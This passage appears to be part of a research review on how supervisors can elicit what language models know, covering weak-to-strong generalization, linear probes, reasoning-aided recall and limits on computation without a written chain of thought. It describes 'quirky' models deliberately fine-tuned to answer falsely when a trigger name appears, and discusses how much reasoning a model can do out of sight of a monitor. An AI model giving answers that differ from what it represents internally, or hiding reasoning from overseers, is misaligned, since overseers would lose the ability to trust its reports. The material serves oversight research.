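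Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, allow the teacher to be wrong. They model the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and assume that some blend of these concepts already gives the right answers, so the weak labels only have to indicate the blend. In their example, the teacher is the small model Falcon 7B, answering in the voice of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it names John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers as examples in its prompt, picks up the style from them but uses its own knowledge to answer correctly that it was Paul Newman.

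Plain fine-tuning on the pirate answers worked less well. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 wrote in pirate style that it would come up with some but gave none, although the original model could do this easily. In the paper's theory, plain training on weak labels can't remove the teacher's errors, but having the strong model rewrite the answers first can. This is less encouraging than the results of Burns and colleagues, perhaps because a whole written answer teaches the student the teacher's content as well as its intentions, while a yes/no label leaves the content to the student.

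### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence, in *Inside-Out*, that models store more knowledge than their answers show. They used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone married, which company made a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from a model, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it never came up.

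They define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one ranks higher. They ranked the answers with three signals visible from outside the model: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They compared these with a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and answer. To stop the probe from learning the facts itself, they made sure that no person, company or other entity in its training questions reappeared in the test.

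One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The list held two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking by probability put the correct answer first in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

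The probe beat the best outside signal on all four kinds of fact in all three main models. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In a smaller run with Qwen3 32B, which has about four times as many parameters, the gap was 12.5%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when the count included only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. A few of these cases may be luck, since even a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first.

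The probe can recognize a correct answer only if it is on the list of candidates. The models' most direct answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues made sure that the list always included the correct answer, the probe reached 32.0%. A supervisor could add a birthplace or a record label from a reference book, but for a question that no person can answer, the correct candidate would have to come from the model's own search or from another model.

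### Probes in models trained to give false answers

Gekhman and colleagues studied models that fail to say what they have stored. A supervisor also has to worry about models that say something different from what they have stored. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models on purpose in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, which produced 96 models. The training rewarded correct answers if the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and a particular kind of mistake if the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, so he marks 23 + 14 = 47 as true and 23 + 14 = 37 as false.

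They then fitted linear probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they reported the share of a gap recovered, here the gap between a probe fitted to Bob's false answers and one fitted to correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of this gap, so its scores still tracked the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

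In a harder test that more closely resembled the supervisor's problem, they fitted the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

Several of the question sets are arithmetic, and the same probe recovered 81% of the gap on hard additions and 88% on hard multiplications. Many of these problems had probably never appeared in the training text, so the model must have worked out at least some of the answers during the pass that the probe read. A probe can therefore read a computed answer if the model can finish the calculation within the pass. On modular arithmetic, which asks for a remainder after adding, the probe recovered 73% of the gap, but the gap ran only from a floor of 0.48 to a ceiling of 0.60. The probe's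 AUROC was therefore about 0.57, barely above chance, because the models could hardly do these problems and left almost nothing for it to read.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same there. On Bob's prompts, where they differ, probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those in the later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe gets at least 95% of the best probe's improvement over chance. This rule worked well in their models, but a very different model might not work out the truth in its middle layers and its output in its later ones.

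The results also depended on how uniform the prompts' wording was. For Mistral 7B, replacing the single fixed wording with a mixture of at least ten cut average recovery across all probing methods from 63% to 41%, although the best method fell only from 87% to 83%. The falsehoods tested were also mild, since they came from a fine-tuned habit tied to one name. This fine-tuning put little pressure on the models to change what they represented about addition, so the experiments don't show how well a probe would work on a model whose training had pushed it to hide the answer from probes.

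### When the reader computes the answer itself

The counting argument leaves one more possible source for the answers, the probe itself. The readout that could factor RSA-896 on its own was an extreme case, but any flexible probe might learn its task from whatever information about the input the activations contain.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check whether a probe reads out what a model represents or memorises the task itself. The paper studies probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. It also trains probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 possible tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo can't have represented these made-up tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity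 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags. The random tags show that the larger network could have reached its score mostly by memorising, so its success is little evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, since it had almost 40,000 sentences to learn from. But no probe could beat chance on the random tags of words that did not occur in the training sentences, as the counting argument predicts.

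Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, presents it as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to activations from written reasoning. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises each word's tag.

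The objection matters more for computed answers. Suppose a powerful probe read the digits of a 40-digit number from the activations and did the primality test itself. On new numbers it would score almost 100% on the real labels and only chance on random ones, so its selectivity would be excellent, even though the model had contributed only the digits. A better control here is to give the same probe the question without the model's activations and see whether it does just as well.

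In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this control on the most powerful readers in use, language models that take in another model's activations and describe them in words. These readers are attractive because a supervisor could ask one what the first model has concluded. On a standard test with questions such as what a country's currency is, a reader trained for the purpose got 64% right from the activations of Llama 3. The same kind of model also got 64% when given only the text of the question. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and it often succeeded, so a reader could recover the question and answer it from its own knowledge.

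To separate the two sources, they invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the first model on their biographies. When the attributes fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, the trained reader named the right country 72% of the time. When both the people and the attributes were made up, the readers scored zero on all six attributes, although the first model had learned them. Further training a reader on similar facts did not help. In that last experiment, a linear probe averaged 25%, where guessing would give 10%. So the activations contained some of the information, but only the linear probe extracted any of it.

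Newer readers of this type, such as the Activation Oracles that *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions, may do better on the same control. If a reader works out a correct verdict on a long proof by itself, the supervisor still gets a correct verdict, but from a second model that also needs supervising, and that verdict is not evidence of what the first model concluded.

### Pretraining leakage

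Burns and colleagues worry that their student models' training text may already have contained the tasks, a problem they call pretraining leakage. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text that people wrote. If that text contained something very close to the right answers, a few labels would only have to get the model to write what a knowledgeable person would, but no such text exists for superhuman judgments.

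The photograph experiment, in which AlexNet supervised DINO, was meant to rule this out. Burns and colleagues froze DINO's parameters and used linear probes as the students, fitting them on 40,000 photographs that AlexNet had labelled and testing them on 10,000 others. The probes outperformed AlexNet, which shows that a weak supervisor's labels can pick out a distinction that DINO had never been taught to name.

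The experiment removes only part of the worry, because its categories are ordinary human ones, such as dog breeds, that differ visibly in the pictures. A model that groups similar pictures together will form something close to those categories without any help. It isn't obvious that a model would group "sound proofs" or "safe programs" as neatly, since two members of either group may look nothing alike.

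Their chess experiment is a partial test of another kind. The training text contained the moves played by people rated 1,800 or higher, while the students were tested on finding the best move in puzzles. The students could have learned good play from these games, but the text did not mark the best move in each position. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any fine-tuning. Leakage isn't the only possible explanation for the contrast with the language tasks, since finding a chess move also takes more calculation than judging the tone of a review.

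Later experiments avoid leakage in narrower ways. Li and colleagues invented people for their study, but the first model was then given their biographies, so it had seen every answer. The arithmetic problems that Mallen and colleagues used are closer to a real test, because many of the answers had probably never been written down and a computer can check them all. The probes recovered those answers well when the model could do the arithmetic in one pass, and recovered almost nothing when it couldn't.

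## Why does thinking help a model recall a fact it already holds?

Models often need a chain of thought to correctly recall facts that involve no working out, such as the name of the club where Oasis played its first gig. This is harder to explain than why a probe can't read a remainder that the model was unable to work out in one pass. If such a fact is in the parameters, one pass ought to find it, and if it isn't, writing for longer ought not to help.

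### Five knowledge profiles

To measure how often this happens, Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Two questions test whether a model encodes the fact (can reproduce it in its original context), four test whether it knows the fact (can answer direct and reversed questions), and four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. The models answered the knowledge questions once with thinking and once without. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 have no special training for reasoning, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step in the thinking condition.

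The answers place each fact, for each model, in one of five knowledge profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts, so more training text would add little. But without thinking, they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. In models trained to reason, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts they encode but can't recall directly. Even with thinking, the best models fail to recall 11–12% of all the facts.

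Size helps much more with storage than with recall. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as the models grew, peaking at 40% without thinking and 33% with it.

Models fail to recall rare facts more often than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as the popular ones (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

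Reversed questions show the same pattern. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when it reversed that order. Thinking added 12 points to the first figure and 19 to the second, which almost closed the gap. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Recall apparently depends on whether the question starts from the same end of the fact as the training text did, and on how often the fact appeared in that order during training.

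### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Thinking to Recall*, a paper from Google Research and two Israeli universities, tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so any difference in the answers comes from how the model uses them. The team sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode, using 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

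Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@100 is 100%. The team averaged this over all the questions.

Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap between pass@k with and without reasoning often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap would close at large k, because 100 attempts would find those answers with or without reasoning. Some of the answers that reasoning brought out must therefore have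 been ones the model almost never gave without it.

Most of the overall gain from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified came from questions that didn't need to be broken into steps. The benchmark marks complex questions, those that need several steps or some reasoning, and about 90% of its questions need only one step. The team found no larger gain on the complex questions than on the simple ones, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it wasn't clear that reasoning helped with the complex ones. There were few complex questions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

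### Extra processing and related facts

To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got 20.6% of first attempts right with reasoning off and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised the figure from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." did not help as much, so the gain came partly from the length of the filler and not just from being in reasoning mode.

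With reasoning off, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning on, it gave the right year, 2018, although its chain of thought only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. The long filler also led to 2018, but the single phrase didn't.

The team calls this the computational buffer effect. The model processes each extra token through all its layers, so it can do more calculation before it has to answer. Filler adds places to calculate side by side, but it doesn't seem to be a way around the depth limit of a single pass, although the paper describes the effect that way. Each layer draws only on the layers below it, and the filler text is the same whatever the model has found so far, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. Filler could plausibly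 help with looking up a fact, where several routes to the answer can run at once, but it would do little for the 130 successive squarings in a primality test.

On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then got worse. On a first attempt, filler did almost as well as real reasoning, which scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly reduced versions of the two question sets. But on a summary measure that gives more weight to large k, real reasoning did much better than filler of any length. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter most for the answers that are hardest to reach.

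The chains of thought rarely contained deductions, but they often mentioned related facts. Asked for the 10th king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The team calls this factual priming, by analogy with how thinking of one thing helps people remember related things.

To test it, they used another model to extract the facts from each chain of thought. They deleted any that only repeated the question or that stated either the correct answer or the one the model had given. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts as part of the question, with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and did considerably better than meaningless text of the same length. When they replaced the chain of thought with these facts, the model did as well on EntityQuestions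 as with its full reasoning, using far fewer tokens.

A list of facts might give the answer away without stating it, so the team repeated the test after deleting every fact that mentioned the correct answer in any context. The gain shrank but was still considerable.

A weakness of priming is that the model may invent the related facts. The team used a model with web search to check the facts in the chains of thought. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with no false facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

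Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the team also compared chains of thought for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of chains with false facts against that of chains without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Some questions had as few as ten chains of one type, and random variation in such small samples flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. False facts probably lower accuracy somewhat, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

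Using only the chains of thought whose facts all passed the check would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The check requires a search engine, which limits its use on questions whose answers nobody has published.

### Training models to search their own memory

If models hold facts that they can't recall, training might improve their recall without teaching them new facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this by using reinforcement learning on trivia questions. The models answered without a chain of thought, and only correct answers were rewarded. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised answers. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to its starting level. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30%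 to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

Before training, each model answered every test question 128 times. Training still fixed 6–13% of the questions that a model had missed all 128 times. A correct answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 tries, so its absence from the sample does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

Yang and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after training. The two curves were close at 256 attempts, so most of the gain came from answers the models had already given occasionally before training. By contrast, in *Thinking to Recall*, even 100 attempts did not close the gap between answering with and without reasoning. It seems that training without a chain of thought mainly makes answers the model can already reach more likely, while reasoning lets it reach more answers.

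Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling models to think step by step slightly improved their recall, even though the models already reasoned by default. This suggests that their earlier training, mostly on mathematics and code, had not taught them to search their memory well. Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning of the open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia, and its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the score rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%. The chains of thought became slightly longer but not visibly better, and often the right answer just appeared earlier.

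Other methods train the model to search its own memory. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes both the search query and the search results. *RING* (2026) describes a model that first memorises a collection of texts and is then rewarded for reproducing the passage that matches a question.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions that need several facts, along with a few related facts that were not enough to answer them, and trained it to write down the missing facts. The reward depended on whether a separate model, which they kept fixed, could answer from the combined list. In a further stage, the model learned to answer directly after reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.4% on three sets of multi-step questions before training and 33.1% after both stages, compared with 27.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning. The researchers report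 that over 80% of the added facts could not be derived from the ones supplied. The model still started from the supplied facts, so this is not a test of unaided memory.

The cleanest evidence on chained facts comes from Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had read. The facts were like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but with made-up names, and the model had to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model reasoned from the facts in its parameters almost as well as it did with all the training documents in its prompt. It could also do this with a second set of invented facts that were not used in the reinforcement learning. The gains from the usual remedy, adding rephrased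 and combined facts to the training text, did not carry over to new facts at all.

Strict reversals, which offer no chain of other facts to follow, remained difficult. One question asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken, when the training text had always put the name before the description. The model recalled one name after another, along with what each person was known for, until it found a match. Each recall went from name to description, the direction it had learned. This worked only if the right name came up and the model remembered that person's description correctly, so accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, far below its accuracy when it could see the documents.

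In both cases, thinking did more than improve access to one stored fact. The conclusion that dogs are warm-blooded did not appear in any training document, so the model worked it out. The diver's name was stored, but the model had to search for it step by step.

### Is it only recall?

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the gains from thinking. It could make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more often right by luck. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model find the fact itself, the explanation they favour.

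A model can score well on pass@k by luck. If it knows nothing about when someone joined a hall of fame and guesses evenly among 20 plausible years, each guess has a 5% chance of being right, but the chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts is over 99%. Lucky guesses are less of a problem with EntityQuestions, because the team chose kinds of fact with many possible answers.

Consistency is a stricter test of recall, because wider guessing makes a model more likely to be right at least once in eight answers, but not in seven of the eight. In models trained to reason, thinking made both outcomes more likely. In most of the Gemma 3 models, step-by-step prompting made at least one correct answer more likely but seven correct answers less likely, as one would expect from more varied guessing. So the claim that thinking aids recall applies mainly to models trained to reason, and prompting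 other models to think may not have the same effect.

A model that answers consistently may still be inferring the answer, though, since it can make the same good inference every time. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model might recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and correctly conclude that Oasis played its first gig there. The model may never have stored that fact.

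Calderon and colleagues' main evidence against inference is that thinking recovered 40–65% of facts that a model had encoded but only 5–20% of those it hadn't. This is suggestive, but a model that hasn't encoded a fact has probably missed related facts too, which leaves it less to infer from, as they acknowledge. The strongest models also have few unencoded facts to compare. If GPT-5 encodes 95–98% of 2,150 facts, only about 40 to 110 are left. Calderon and colleagues also argue that looking up a stored fact is the simpler explanation when a question needs only one step. That is reasonable for most of the facts, but it doesn't show which answers a model recalled and which it inferred.

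Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the correct answer as a hint and let them continue. In 16 open models, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned instead, at least one of 16 sampled chains of thought reached the right answer for 77% of the errors that the hint fixed, compared with 59% of all its errors. The hint and the reasoning therefore bring out largely the same facts, and many failures of recall seem to happen when the model starts its answer.

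A hint can also help a model guess, just as someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore also gave the model a wrong start of the same type, such as "L" for London, that it had given about the same probability as the correct one. Four models continued more confidently from the correct start in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models had some knowledge of the right answer, but for many questions the hint may have helped only by narrowing the options.

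### What a supervisor can miss

A supervisor who asks GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro direct questions and forbids thinking would wrongly conclude that the model lacks a quarter or more of these facts. An experiment in which the strong student answers in a single pass also underestimates what the model knows, and so does its strong ceiling, except where fine-tuning happens to improve recall, as it did for Yang and colleagues.

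A probe fitted to the activations at the end of the question may miss these facts too. If the model needs several hundred tokens of filler before it can answer, those activations may not yet hold the answer in a form that a simple probe can read. This is an inference, because the recall experiments did not fit probes. A supervisor has a better chance of detecting these facts if she supplies a candidate answer and reads the activations as the model processes it. The probes on product makers and record labels worked this way, and they identified some correct answers that the model had never given in 1,000 attempts.

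Training experiments also suggest that models can recognise a fact before they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as which drug cures a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was correct before they could name the cure. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure fell sharply, while their ability to check a proposed cure declined much less.

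A model's confirmation of a proposed answer can still be misleading. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the old cure with a new one in the training text, the models named only the new cure but accepted both as correct. A supervisor whose proposed answer is confirmed should therefore propose the alternatives too. Sok and colleagues found a related limit in Llama 3.1 8B. When given the start of a correct answer, it usually continued more confidently than from other starts, but less confidently than from the start of the wrong answer it preferred. Its confidence was therefore not a reliable way to pick the right answer from candidates it generated itself.

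Thinking helps a model produce more of what it knows, but it also makes the source of an answer harder to identify. A researcher can check whether a model stored a Wikipedia fact by having it complete the original passage. A verdict on a new proof has no original passage, so when a model gives one after a chain of thought, a supervisor can't use this test to tell whether the model recalled something, inferred it or guessed.

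## How much can a model work out before it writes anything?

If a probe finds the answer in a model's activations at the end of a question, the model may have stored that answer or worked it out on the spot. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. He proposed testing this by asking which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that when Gemini 3 Pro has to answer immediately, it gets this right 80% of the time with filler text in its prompt and 20% of the time without it.

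How often a model can do this depends on how much work fits into a single pass.

### Layers as a limit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer gathers information from the tokens so far and then runs the result through a small network. Each layer does thousands of calculations at once, but one that needs another's result generally has to wait for a later layer. A model with 60 layers therefore has about 60 rounds in which to build one result on another, unless it writes something down and starts again from the first layer.

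Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, gave this limit a name. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation it can do without passing through something readable, such as a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that a developer can work out from a model's design before training it. They treat the model as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and count the gates along the longest path. For a standard transformer, this comes to roughly

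L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token, S is the number of tokens in the input, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 activations per token and an input of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of activations adds only 240 to this, and doubling the length of the input adds 60, because a circuit can add up a long list of numbers in pairs, and a list twice as long takes just one more round. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

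Among open models, depth follows the number of layers closely and has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that has both a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000.

### What written steps add

Complexity theorists have studied what a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compute, given the best possible parameters, as its questions get longer. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when each gate can take any number of inputs and output the majority value. This class includes adding a list of numbers, but it is believed not to include, in general, following a chain of steps where each depends on the last.

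Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the model gains from different numbers of written steps:

| Written steps, for a question of n tokens | What a model with a fixed number of layers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can compute by reading the question once |
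| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain why a very short chain of thought adds so little. If the question has 1,024 tokens and the model may write ten tokens, each a yes or a no, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit could check them all at once and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it. With 1,024 written tokens, there are far too many chains to do this. They also prove that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit of T gates. For each token, the model looks up the values of a gate's two inputs, works out the gate's output and writes it down for later gates to use.

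One of the tested problems resembles a cup game. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the third. Shuffle A swaps the first and third cups, shuffle B moves every cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front, and shuffle C swaps the second and fourth. If the order is A, B, C, the ball moves from place 3 to place 1, then 2, then 4. If the order is B, A, C, it moves to place 4, stays there, then moves to place 2. Because the order matters, a model can't get the answer by counting how often each shuffle occurs. If it writes down the ball's place after every shuffle, it only has to apply one shuffle at a time, however long the list is.

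Without writing, the model can still merge A and B into a single shuffle, merge the next two, and then merge the results, continuing until one shuffle is left. Eight shuffles take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten. A model with enough layers could therefore handle quite a long list, but if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, then for any fixed number of layers, some list is too long.

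Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the full version of this problem, which asks where all five cups end up. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the intermediate arrangements learned the task. A third group was trained to predict the same arrangements but couldn't write them down and read them back, and it also failed. So the written steps helped because the models could use them, not only because they gave the models more to learn from.

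Repeated squaring is harder to shorten. If you start from 3 and keep squaring, taking the remainder after division by 101 each time, you get 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88. When nobody has factored the divisor, no known method finds the hundredth term much faster than working through the terms before it. The primality test for the 40-digit number uses this kind of repeated squaring.

These theorems describe what happens as questions grow without end, so experiments have to determine how long a list of shuffles a particular 60-layer model can handle. The theorems also prove only that suitable parameters exist, so experiments have to test whether training will find them.

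### Joining two facts without writing

The shortest chain has two links, as in the question about Tesla's age and radon. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested such chains with 693 sets of invented facts, like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", so that no model could have seen the answers before. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts from every set. For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on the joined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and kept back the joined questions for the other 243 as a test.

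The four models did well on new questions that combined facts when they could use a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, they all scored at chance, although they could recall each fact separately.

A possible reason is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. If it can look up Hay's birthplace only in layer 10 but doesn't work out that Russ's spouse is Hay until layer 20, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the facts needed first into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the facts needed second into higher ones. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Training the model to represent the middle person, Hay, at the right point in the question didn't help either.

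The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that Python is the favourite programming language of Kevin, an invented person, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language.

Newer models do much better when all the facts are real. On two-link questions like the radon one, GPT-4 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-link questions correctly. For example, it named the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37, so Nebraska, so goldenrod). Every model was at or near chance on four-link questions. Users can't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so the test used a workaround and counted any reply that came with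 reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

Models may have memorised some of the combined answers from text that mentions both facts, which probably explains part of their success on older sets of real questions. Memorisation is less likely here because the new questions link facts arbitrarily, for example by asking for the Nobel laureate of the year found by adding rubidium's atomic number to 1900.

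How the model learned the facts probably matters more. A well-known fact appears in training text in many settings, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as a step toward another answer, so it helps the model to store the fact where its upper layers can reach it from a middle term. An invented fact learned in fine-tuning appears mostly as the answer to a direct question, so storing it there has no such benefit. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found in their small model. It also fits the result with Kevin, where the model had learned the second link, from Python to its creator, in pretraining. And it may explain why putting the facts in the right layers failed, perhaps because the higher layers had learned to respond to Hay's name in the question, not to a "Hay" that lower layers had worked out.

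Another experiment used the same real facts but put a table for each link in the prompt, so the model didn't need to recall them. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 followed two and three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. Any layer can read the prompt, whereas a fact stored in the parameters is available only at the layers that hold it. Models were also better at adding up the answers to several simple questions than at following a chain of the same length, as one would expect if they can do independent lookups at the same time but must do dependent ones in turn.

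### Minutes of human work

Chains of facts are a narrow test. Redwood Research measured something broader, the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people need for questions that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. The study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The researchers estimated how long each question would take a person with pencil, paper and a calculator, using recorded times, their own small trials, or estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. For each model, they then fitted a curve of success against human time and took the point where it crosses 50% as the time horizon.

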